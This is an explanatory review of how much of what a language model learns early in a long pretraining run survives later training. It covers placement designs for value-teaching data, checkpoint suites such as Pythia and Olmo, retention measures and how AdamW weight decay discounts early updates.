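# Persistence and Forgetting of Behaviors Learned Early in Long Pretraining Runs

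## The stages of a pretraining run and what it means for something to persist

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in stages. The longest by far is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large collection of web pages, code, papers and books. Later, much shorter stages turn the network into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and behaves fairly consistently. Anything the network learns early in pretraining has to survive an enormous amount of further training to be present in the finished system. Researchers have long asked which early learning lasts in neural networks, and the question now matters in practice for language models because several research groups propose teaching values from the start of pretraining.

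### From the first step to the assistant

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69; a probability of 0.05 means a loss of 3.0. Training software averages the loss over a batch of text, works out how a small change in each of the network's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that determine its output) would change that average, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. One such update is a step. In simplified form:

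$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,(u_t + \lambda\, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $u_t$ is the change computed from the current batch, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly toward zero at every step and is one suspected cause of forgetting. Apart from some running averages of recent updates, only $w_t$ carries over what the model learned from earlier batches, and no term in the rule protects that learning from later updates.

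Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the scale of a pretraining run. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Each pretraining batch for their 7-billion-parameter model held 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, so the 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining took roughly 1.4 million steps. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, a warmup that covered about 8 billion tokens, little more than a thousandth of the run. The rate then fell along a stretched cosine curve to a tenth of the peak.

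Other developers hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, a schedule called warmup-stable-decay. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) points out that the loss falls much faster during this final decay than in the rest of training, and according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers commonly save their best data for this phase. This practice changes the data and the learning rate at the same time, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) objects that its wide use does not show that the pairing is the best one.

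This late stage, called midtraining, uses selected data and usually a falling learning rate. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, give the usual reasons for it: by then another trillion tokens of ordinary web text adds little, and smaller steps reduce the noise in the updates. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code, question answering and instructions. The learning rate restarted at about seven times its value at the end of pretraining, then fell linearly to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to handle longer inputs from another 50 billion tokens, which included many long documents.

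The model at this point is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but has not yet been trained specifically to be an assistant. Post-training does that. For Olmo 3, it consists of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference optimization on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model itself generates. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of pretraining.

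Midtraining is sometimes much larger. By the same count, SmolLM3, another open model, had 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of midtraining, so midtraining made up more than a quarter of its base-model training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes 1.26 trillion midtraining tokens per model, with the learning rate held constant for all but the last 0.21 trillion. Something learned before midtraining may therefore be followed by 150 billion more tokens of base-model training or by several trillion.

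### How early is early

The first 10 percent of a 2-trillion-token run is 200 billion tokens. Another 1.8 trillion follow, and midtraining and post-training may come after that. In the Olmo 3 run, the first 10 percent is 593 billion tokens, or about 141,000 steps. The learning rate is still close to its peak at the end of this period, so the next updates are about as large as the ones that taught the model its early behaviors.

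Controlled experiments on safety and values are much shorter than this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens to test whether models learn a written set of values better when it is taught throughout pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens to study how stories about AI affect a model's behavior. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. Each of these runs is about a tenth as long as Olmo 3's. A behavior that lasts to the end of one of them has persisted through less than an eighth of the text that would follow it in the larger run.

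Model size explains part of the gap, since small models need less data, but a gap remains in tokens per parameter. The 3-billion-parameter model of Minder and colleagues was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, and Olmo 3 on about 850. Recent production systems use hundreds to thousands, as *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes, although roughly 20 would make the best use of a fixed training budget.

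### Passages, facts, features and dispositions

"What the model learned early" covers several quite different things, and researchers test for them in different ways.

A passage is a stretch of training text that the model can reproduce word for word when given the opening. To test for this verbatim memorization, researchers give the model the first lines of a text, such as a software licence, and check whether its continuation matches the original token for token.

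A fact is less tied to exact wording, because a model that has learned it can answer a question in words that no training document used. Researchers often invent facts so that they know exactly which ones a model has seen. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, for instance, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained on biographies of fictitious people, with details such as each person's hometown and employer.

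Internal features are patterns of activity inside the network that represent some property of the text, such as its language or its harmfulness. They may not be visible in the output, so researchers look for them with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the network's internal activity. Sam and colleagues trained probes to tell safe from harmful web text.

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing, deceiving, or putting truthfulness above care. It isn't contained in any single sentence, and one question can't establish whether a model has it. Tice and colleagues gave their models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned course of action, and counted how often the models chose each. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws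 on when a prompt assigns it a particular role. This is a fair description of what early training would have to change in order to shape values.

A model may be unable to recite any page of its early training data and still rely on the grammar it learned from it. Evidence that a model forgets passages is therefore weak evidence that it loses dispositions. A feature can also persist in the model without producing any behaviour.

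### Three senses in which something can persist

In the simplest sense, a behavior persists if the model still shows it, for example by reciting a passage, answering a question or refusing a request. Most evaluations measure this, but failing such a test doesn't prove that the model has lost what it learned. Palit and colleagues pretrained a network on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped with those of only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered although none of those biographies had reappeared, and then declined permanently. The network had no other source for the recovered facts, so it must have retained them while it was failing to recall them. The experiment used fine-tuning on synthetic data, which is very different from pretraining on trillions of tokens of web text, but a single test at a checkpoint during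 the collapse would have wrongly suggested that those facts were gone.

A behaviour can also persist as savings, meaning that it no longer shows but the model relearns it faster than a model that never had it would learn it. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments of 1885. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) demonstrate savings in speech-recognition networks, which they compare to children adopted from abroad who lose their first language. They trained a network on German for 8,400 steps and then on French alone. Within 4,000 steps its accuracy on German had dropped to 25.9 percent, about the same as with shuffled audio (25.4 percent). When training on German resumed, the network reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than networks that had trained only on French.

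What relearning speed shows depends on the comparison, because a network that already handles speech may well learn German faster than a fresh one, whether or not it once knew German. Studies use different baselines. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) lists the learner's own earlier trajectory, alternative associations and never-exposed models among them. Plantinga and colleagues added networks that had gone from English to French, to check whether any earlier language was enough. The networks that had once learned German still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than these, so nearly all of the advantage came from the German itself.

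The remaining sense of persistence is path dependence, in which the early content is gone but has changed what the model learned afterwards. It is present when two models with different beginnings and the same later training end up different. Plantinga and colleagues take as a precedent an older result by Achille, Rovere and Soatto. Image classifiers first trained on blurred pictures stayed worse at their task after the pictures became sharp, while classifiers first trained on upside-down pictures recovered. The blur left a lasting gap in what the networks went on to learn. Path dependence was weaker in the speech networks. The former German network ended level with a French-only network on French (93.6 against 93.7 percent), but its internal organization stayed slightly closer to that of a German network than one would expect without the early exposure. Most of this extra similarity may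 come from early exposure to any related language, since the English-to-French networks showed nearly as much of it.

Path dependence is the hardest of these to establish in a language model, because it takes at least two full pretraining runs that differ only at the start. Tice and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, which was too much compute for them to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Without repeats, a small difference between two finished models could be due to chance.

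### Three placements, and why two of them get confused

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 2 trillion tokens, including 20 billion tokens of stories in which an AI system admits its mistakes. The developer can put all the stories in the first tenth of the run (early-only placement, or front-loading in the strict sense), spread them evenly across the run (placement throughout), or save them for the end (late placement).

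| Placement | Stories in the first 200B tokens | Stories in the middle 1.6T | Stories in the last 200B | Training after the last story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-only | 20B | 0 | 0 | 1.8T tokens |
| Throughout | 2B | 16B | 2B | almost none |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 20B | almost none |

Papers and headlines tend to call both of the upper rows "early", which causes much of the confusion about the subject. If the model with stories throughout admits its mistakes more often than a model without them, the early lessons may have lasted. It is equally possible that the network loses each story within a few billion tokens and fresh ones keep replacing it. Only the early-only model can be used to distinguish these explanations, because only its training on stories stops long before the test.

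Adding a model trained on the stories only at the end of the run still doesn't show whether early exposure matters. If including the stories throughout works better than including them only at the end, exposure before the end helped, but the benefit could come from the middle of the run or from mixing the stories with a wider range of other text. Testing whether the beginning matters requires a model trained on the stories only at the beginning, or one trained on them throughout the run except at the beginning.

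Most of the experiments on values have neither. Minder and colleagues describe alignment "from token zero" and conclude that shaping values early is critical. Their lessons are short first-person comments assessing the text against a written set of values. They insert these into about a tenth of the documents, and in the token-zero models the comments continue to the end of pretraining. The comparison with late placement is otherwise careful, since both sides use exactly the same training tokens. It supports the claim that values take hold better when the lessons run through the whole of pretraining than when they come only at the end, but it does not test whether lessons in only the first tenth, or the first half, would have been enough.

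In other designs, the amount of data changes along with the timing. Tice and colleagues gave 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic stories to the models that saw them throughout training, but only half a billion to those that saw them late. Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at 0, 20 or 60 percent of the run and kept using it from then on, so models that started earlier also saw more of it. Their delayed models come closest to a run without the early safety data, but the text they saw before that data was introduced had been filtered for safety, so it wasn't a neutral substitute. The German-to-French networks are a true early-only case, but they were trained to transcribe speech, which differs from language-model pretraining.

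### Foundations or overwriting

Later learning may build on early lessons, which would make them harder to revise. Values present from the start should then hold better than values added at the end, and Minder and colleagues argue along these lines. But later training may instead overwrite early lessons, since every step alters the same weights. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) shows that the weights under AdamW, the dominant optimizer, can be treated as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates count for less and less. If stories appear only in the first 200 billion tokens of a 2-trillion-token run, their effect should still be measurable at the end on the first view, but almost gone on the second. The speech networks offer some support for both views, because Plantinga and colleagues found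 that a trace of German remained in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process the sound, but almost none in the eight above.

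## Measuring forgetting with saved checkpoints and a known data order

A researcher needs a series of checkpoints from a training run and a record of its data order, which lists the examples used in each step, to find out whether early learning lasts or later training overwrites it. Few developers publish both, so much of the evidence on forgetting in pretraining comes from a small number of open model suites.

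A full checkpoint holds the weights, two running averages that the optimizer keeps for every weight, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes the training software for the OLMo models. For a model with 166.7 billion parameters, the weights take up 621 GiB, and so does each average. The weights alone are enough to test what a model remembers at a given step, but restarting the run faithfully from that step also requires the rest of the checkpoint.

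### Models with a published history

Researchers still rely on Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models of eight sizes on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and another eight on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Models of every size received the same data in the same order, and a published tool rebuilds any batch exactly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained new models of 31 million parameters on that sequence. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs per size for sizes up to 410 million parameters. Each run has different starting weights and a different shuffle of the data, so researchers can see how much two runs differ by chance.

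Pythia's 300 billion training tokens are few by current standards, and the OLMo family's training runs are closer in length to modern ones. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used checkpoints spanning four trillion tokens from the smallest OLMo 2 model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used a separate series from the same model, saved every 1,000 steps over the first 76 billion tokens. This series covers the first 2 percent of the run, where most suites have few checkpoints.

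The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 Olmo 3 checkpoints, half from pretraining and half from the two shorter stages that follow. Ai2 also released the training data, code and logs, according to the Olmo team's post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models* (2025) in the newsletter Interconnects, so the data order should be recoverable. The later Olmo 3.1 adds no new pretraining run, since the model that *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists under that name is a post-trained version of the Olmo 3 base.

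Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, differ mainly in their training data, which is mostly natural language for Amber and leans toward code for Crystal. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) sampled about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens. That spacing is close enough to show when an ability appears, but too wide to measure the loss on a batch just after the model trained on it.

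Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built Hubble, the suite designed most directly for studying what models memorize. They trained pairs of models that differ only in whether the training data contained inserted passages.

| Suite | Model sizes | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B, in two versions | 300B | 154 per model | Public, batch by batch |
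| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M, nine new runs per size | 300B | 154 per run | Public for every run |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T for the 1B model | 37 in the first 76B tokens of the 1B model, with more up to the end | Reconstructed for the first stage |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T for the 7B model | At least 42 for the 7B model | Data, code and logs public |
| Hubble | 1B, 8B | 100B or 500B | Public | Public, including the inserted passages |

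### Retention as a number

Retention is the share of the gain from seeing an example that is still present later. With loss as the measure,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{never}} - L_{\text{now}}}{L_{\text{never}} - L_{\text{after}}}$$

where $L_{\text{never}}$ is the loss on a passage for a model that never trained on it, $L_{\text{after}}$ is the loss just after training on it, and $L_{\text{now}}$ is the loss at some later point. Suppose a model that never saw the passage has a loss of 2.80, which means that it gives a typical token a probability of about 6 percent. Just after training on the passage the loss is 2.30 (10 percent), and 100 billion tokens later it is 2.70. The gain was 0.50 and 0.10 of it is left, so $R = 0.2$. At $R = 1$ the model has forgotten nothing, and at $R = 0$ it does no better than if it had never seen the passage.

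The formula is harder to apply than it looks, because the model keeps improving at everything else. Take a passage from early in a run, when the loss without it would be 2.80 and the loss just after it is 2.50. By the end of the run, the loss on this passage is 2.45. It has never been lower, and with 2.80 as the baseline $R$ comes out at 1.17, as if the model now remembered the passage better than when it had just seen it. But a twin model that had never trained on the passage would have improved too, say to 2.50, because it would have learned more about English in general. Only 0.05 of the final result comes from the passage itself, against 0.30 at the start, and true retention is 0.17. Each loss therefore needs a never-seen baseline from the same step:

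$$R(t) = \frac{L_{\text{never}}(t) - L_{\text{seen}}(t)}{L_{\text{never}}(s) - L_{\text{seen}}(s)}$$

with $s$ the step just after exposure and $t$ the later one. The ratio also works for a disposition, with the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in place of the loss.

### Four ways to measure it

The method that takes the least compute needs only the finished model and the data order. The researcher rebuilds the old batches, runs the final weights over them without further training, and plots the loss on each batch against the step at which the model trained on it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* calls the result a training re-evaluation curve. In a shuffled run all batches are about equally difficult on average, so a slope in the curve reflects retention. However, one set of weights gives only the numerator of the formula,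 which is the advantage that remains, and not the initial advantage it is divided by.

Forgetting can also be measured by following one batch across checkpoints. A researcher using Pythia could pick the batch from step 50,000, since there is a checkpoint right after it and another 1,000 steps before. Later checkpoints give the forgetting curve. The baseline at step 60,000 can come from batches the run hasn't reached yet, because the model has never seen them and they come from the same shuffled collection. No such batches remain at the end of the run, but the standard Pythia models stopped 34 billion tokens short of the full Pile, and that unused text can serve instead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, summarize the usual finding of such studies, that the probability of a sequence rises sharply after the first exposure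 and then drifts back toward the average.

Both of these methods compare a passage with similar passages. Inserting text on purpose lets researchers test the same passage on a model that never saw it. Wei and colleagues took book excerpts, benchmark questions and invented biographies, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They inserted each copy between two ordinary documents. The insertions made up less than 0.1% of the training text, and the researchers found no damage to the models' general abilities. The texts assigned zero copies provide one never-seen baseline, and a twin model trained without any insertions provides another. In most of their Hubble models, the copies can appear anywhere in the run. Six additional models received them only in particular phases, and Wei and colleagues report that models can forget text that stops appearing.

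The method that takes the most compute is to retrain with the same data moved. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* trained ten models of 610 million parameters for each learning-rate schedule it tested. Each model received 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich mixture, which filled a different tenth of the run for each of the ten models. The model that received the mixture in the first tenth saw it only early in training, a condition that most experiments on values lack. This method measures how a block of data affected the finished model's general coding skill, whereas the other three usually measure memory for particular passages.

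Retraining takes less compute when it restarts from a checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues repeated only the last 7 or 21 percent of Pythia's training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on a benchmark they had targeted. Restarting from a late checkpoint doesn't help researchers study early data, because changing the first tenth of a run means repeating the other nine tenths as well.

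### What can distort the measurement

A model may seem to remember a passage well because it saw something very similar again later. Near-duplicates are common in web text; when Biderman and colleagues removed them from the Pile, it shrank from over 300 billion tokens to 207 billion. To avoid this problem, Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 documents that matched the passages they inserted. The deduplicated Pythia models trained without near-duplicates for the first two thirds of the run. But they trained for the same 300 billion tokens as the standard models, so from about step 99,000 they were going through the data a second time. Anyone studying forgetting with them has to stop at that step or treat the later ones as replay.

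Passages also differ in difficulty, usually by far more than the effect of forgetting on loss. A software licence has a low loss wherever it appears in the run, and a page of poetry has a high one. Shuffling evens out these differences if the researcher averages over enough text. It doesn't help with comparisons across stages that use different data, such as pretraining and midtraining, because the early and late batches contain different kinds of text.

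The effect of the learning rate is harder to separate from the effect of time. A batch near the end of a run is followed by little training, and the learning rate is low by then, so later updates disturb the weights less. This helps retention, but the low learning rate also means that the batch itself changed the weights less. The most recent data is therefore not always the best retained. Under one schedule with a sudden drop in the learning rate, the re-evaluation curve was lowest before the drop, well before the end of the run.

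Finally, some differences between runs are due to chance. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models of the same size, trained with different seeds, on multiple-choice science questions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. At the end of training, the typical agreement between two seeds was only about 0.5, although their overall accuracy was similar. So when a model answers a question correctly early in training and wrongly at the end, the change may be due to chance rather than forgetting. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers whose loss had spiked during training. With only one run per condition, a researcher could easily mistake such an outlier for an effect of the training data. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

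### A flat curve in 2024

An early attempt to measure forgetting in pretraining shows how these problems combine. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) on 490 million tokens, then re-evaluated it on samples from each part of the training data. They measured perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. A perplexity of 300 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. Perplexity should have been higher on the early data if the model had forgotten it, but it was about the same from the beginning of the data to the end.

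The model that Liao and colleagues trained may have had few memories of particular passages to lose, which is a simpler explanation than their suspicion that perplexity failed to detect the forgetting. Its average perplexity was 304, a loss of about 5.7, while the Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested have a loss of about 3. A model with a loss of 5.7 has barely learned English. A version that also replayed earlier examples reached a perplexity of 281, which Liao and colleagues took as indirect evidence of forgetting. This evidence is weak because an undertrained model is likely to improve with almost any additional training.

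Their next experiment used a smaller GPT-2 and more data. They trained it on one collection of text and then on another, and continued to test it on the first. Perplexity on the first collection kept falling during training on the second, which is again the problem of general improvement. The share of tokens the model predicted correctly dipped slightly at the switch and then rose.

They then looked only at passages about entities, such as named people and places, that were common in the first collection and rarer in the second. In one new test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before an entity's name and checked whether the name appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. In another, they gave it a passage ending in the name and counted how many of the following 32 tokens it reproduced. Scores on both tests dropped clearly at the switch and recovered slowly, while perplexity on the same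 passages partly recovered. This is reasonable evidence that an average over all tokens can hide the loss of rare, specific information, because common words make up most of the average and the model keeps training on them in every later document.

The evidence that replay reduces forgetting is weaker. With both collections shuffled together, the ordinary model produced the missing name in 0.527 percent of cases. Replaying randomly chosen entity passages raised this to 0.550 percent, while replaying passages similar to the current batch lowered it to 0.459 percent. The test set had about 200,000 samples, so the improvement was about 45 names, which sampling error alone could explain. Training on the test passages immediately before the test raised the score to 1.446 percent, so there was plenty of room for a better method. These figures aren't enough to calculate retention because they include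 no score for names the model had never seen.

Liao and colleagues also trained a model intensively on selected passages and then returned to ordinary data from the same source. Recall fell steeply even though the type of text hadn't changed. Models trained on the passages more times started with higher recall, but most of that lead disappeared with further training. Returning to the passages every 1,000 steps, for five passes each time, raised both the peaks in recall and the low points between them.

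### Detecting the data order in a finished model

If later data leaves a stronger trace than earlier data, the order of training should be detectable in the finished model. Kuditipudi and colleagues used this idea to test whether one model derives from another. They compare a trained model to a palimpsest, a parchment whose older writing is still partly visible under newer writing.

The test takes a large random sample of training passages, up to a million sequences of 64 tokens, and computes the log-probability that the finished model gives to each. It then ranks the passages by this number and by the step at which they appeared, and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. To control for difficulty, it can first subtract the log-probability from a reference model that trained on similar data in a different order:

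$$\phi = \rho\big(\log p_{\text{model}}(x_i) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $t_i$ is the step at which passage $x_i$ appeared. The subtraction reduces the text needed by about a factor of ten. Because the developer shuffled the data at random, a model with no connection to the run should show a correlation near zero, whatever the passages contain. The test can therefore give an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this large by chance.

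The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but still easy to detect because with a million passages chance produces correlations of only about 0.001. Across more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that position in the run explains only about 1 percent of the variation in rank, so the test is strong evidence that a trace exists but is faint. The faintness may be why Biderman and colleagues found in 2023 that position made no difference to which sequences Pythia memorized.

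Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the final checkpoints of two OLMo models for traces of the data order from their first pass through the data. The models had trained for another 544 billion and 2.3 trillion tokens after that pass. They still detected the order, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴, although detecting it in the longer run took four times as much text. This is some of the best available evidence that trillions of tokens of further training don't completely erase what came before. It is only weak evidence about the very beginning of a run, because the correlation would also be positive if the trace of the first tenth had vanished and only later parts of that pass had left a mark.

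Text generated by a model provides much less evidence of its training order than its probabilities do. In another version of the test, Kuditipudi and colleagues generated text from a Pythia model and counted how many eight-token phrases it shared with each of the first 100,000 training batches. At step 100,000, they could detect the order of the batches from 19.2 million tokens of generated text. At the end of the run, 43,000 steps later, the same amount of text gave no significant result.

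The test also found an error in one of the suites. The published model pythia-2.8b-deduped was almost certainly trained on the standard Pile, despite its label. It shows no correlation with the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91) and a very clear one with the order of the standard Pile (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A researcher who re-evaluated the model on the batches documented as early would get a flat curve however much it had forgotten.

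## How the optimizer discounts early updates

In a well-shuffled run, the last batches contain the same kinds of text as the first, so no new subject displaces an old one. The finished model still tends to fit late batches better than early ones, partly because weight decay shrinks whatever earlier batches contributed to each weight.

### The weights as an average of past updates

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, showed that this shrinking turns the weights into a moving average of past updates. If $x_t = -u_t/\lambda$ is the change computed from a batch, rescaled by the weight decay $\lambda$, the update rule at learning rate $\eta_t$ becomes

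$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t + \eta_t\lambda\,x_t$$

This has the form of a moving average: the new value is mostly the old value, plus a small share of the latest entry. Applying it over and over from the first step to the last gives

$$w_{\text{end}} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i x_i + w_{\text{start}}\prod_{j=1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda), \qquad c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

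The coefficient $c_i$ is the weight of update $i$ in the finished model. It starts at $\eta_i\lambda$, and every later step multiplies it by a number slightly below one. If $\eta\lambda$ were 0.1 throughout, the last update would have weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the one before that 0.081. The $c_i$ and the coefficient of the random starting weights add up to one, so a larger share for recent updates leaves less for old ones.

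At a constant learning rate, an update's contribution falls to 37 percent after $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. As a fraction of the whole run, this timescale is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\lambda D}$$

with $B$ the tokens in a batch and $D$ the tokens in the run. A model with $\tau = 0.05$ mostly averages over the last stretch of its training, while one with $\tau = 1$ gives the beginning a substantial share.

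### A worked example

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 4 million tokens, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003 and the timescale is about 33,000 steps, or 133 billion tokens. The learning rate and batch size are close to Olmo 3's, and *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey et al., 2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay in language-model training.

In a run of 100,000 steps (0.4 trillion tokens), an update made 10 percent of the way through has 90,000 steps after it, and $(1-0.00003)^{90{,}000}$, or about 7 percent, of its contribution remains at the end. In a run of 500,000 steps (2 trillion tokens), an update also made 10 percent of the way through has 450,000 steps after it, and about one millionth of its contribution remains.

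A falling learning rate weakens this discounting. Bergsma and colleagues extended the average to learning rates that change during the run, and showed that learning rate decay makes the coefficients more even. Each late step adds less of its own update and erases less of the earlier ones. With linear decay to zero, the learning rates after the first 10 percent of the run sum to 45 percent of their total under a constant rate, and the early update in the longer run keeps about 0.2 percent of its contribution. The table leaves out warmup.

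| Run | Learning rate | Left of an update made at 10% | Share of the average from the first tenth | Share from the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4T tokens | Constant | 7% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 0.4T tokens | Linear to zero | 30% | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| 2T tokens | Constant | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 78% |
| 2T tokens | Linear to zero | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% |

Decaying the learning rate to zero greatly increases the weight of updates from the first tenth of the 2-trillion-token run, but their share is still far below the 10 percent that equal weighting would give. The updates with the most weight come about three quarters of the way through, because earlier updates are discounted over more subsequent training and later ones are smaller when they are made.

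The example also assumes that the developer keeps the weight decay at 0.1 however long the run is. Wang and Aitchison advise lowering it as the dataset grows, because they found that the best timescale stayed a roughly constant fraction of the dataset in image classifiers and a language model of 124 million parameters. Under this rule, the developer would use 0.02 for the 2-trillion-token run, and at a constant learning rate the update at 10 percent would keep 7 percent of its contribution, just as in the shorter run. *Power Lines* (2025) applied the timescale to language-model pretraining. According to the summary in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, it found that the best $\tau$ shrinks as the number of tokens per parameter grows, so well-tuned longer runs should forget a larger share of their data. How heavily a run has discounted an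 update therefore depends on more than the number of tokens since that update.

### Re-evaluation curves and the placement test

If the average describes real training, its coefficients should predict which batches a finished model fits best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* tested this on nearly 600 re-evaluation curves from models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. In a typical curve, the finished model's loss on early batches is about as high as its loss on text it never saw. The loss falls to a minimum on batches from later in the run, then rises again on the last batches if the learning rate goes to zero.

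The timescale $\tau$ largely determines where the valley lies. In models with 610 million parameters, the curves had nearly the same shape when $\tau$ was the same, even if the batch size, learning rate or weight decay differed. A larger $\tau$ moved the valley earlier. Curves for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters also lined up when $\tau$ was similar and each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The valley became shallower with more tokens per parameter, so a single batch probably has less lasting effect in the very long runs that developers now favor, whenever it appears in training.

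*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) supports the role of weight decay with a different measurement. Models pretrained with more weight decay had a smaller gap between their loss on training text and their loss on unseen text. A smaller gap means that less of the specific training text remains in the model, but the comparison can't show whether the model forgot the text or never learned it well.

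The placement test relates the re-evaluation curves to coding skill. A code-rich tenth of the data was moved through ten positions in a 50-billion-token run, and each position was judged by the loss on unseen text from the code-rich mixture. Under all three learning-rate schedules, the best position was where the re-evaluation curve was lowest, even when that was before a sudden drop in the learning rate. With linear decay to zero, it was the last tenth of the run. Only the best position beat spreading the code-rich data evenly through the run.

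The most important result for early data, which the researchers mention only briefly, is that all 30 models did better on the code-rich text than a model trained only on the general mixture, including those that got their code in the first tenth of training. These early-only models received the code during warmup, when the learning rate was still rising, and then trained on 45 billion tokens from a mixture with no GitHub code. Some benefit remained at the end. However, the run was short, at 82 tokens per parameter, and the benefit may not last through trillions of tokens.

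### Why the average is not the whole explanation

The coefficients alone predict more early retention than the curves show. The researchers tested a schedule in which the learning rate repeatedly fell to zero and rose again, so the coefficients had several peaks. The late peaks produced clear dips in the re-evaluation curve, but the early ones produced much weaker dips. The predictor in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* therefore has a second factor:

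$$\hat{L}(\hat{t}) = 1 - c(\hat{t})^{p}\,\hat{t}^{\,m}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the fraction of the run completed when the model saw the batch, $c(\hat{t})$ is the coefficient at that point, and $\hat{L}$ is the re-evaluation loss, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. The exponent $p$ is fixed at 0.5, and $m$ depends on $\tau$ and the number of tokens per parameter. For a batch at 10 percent of the run, the factor $\hat{t}^{\,m}$ is 0.1 if $m = 1$ and 0.001 if $m = 3$. The smaller factor flattens the early part of the curve almost completely. When the rule for $m$ was fitted only on the smallest models, the predicted curves for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters correlated with the measured ones at about 0.98. Using a single value of $m$ for all runs gave a correlation of 0.84 in a test at 610 million parameters. The formula predicts only the shape of a curve, not the depth of its valley.

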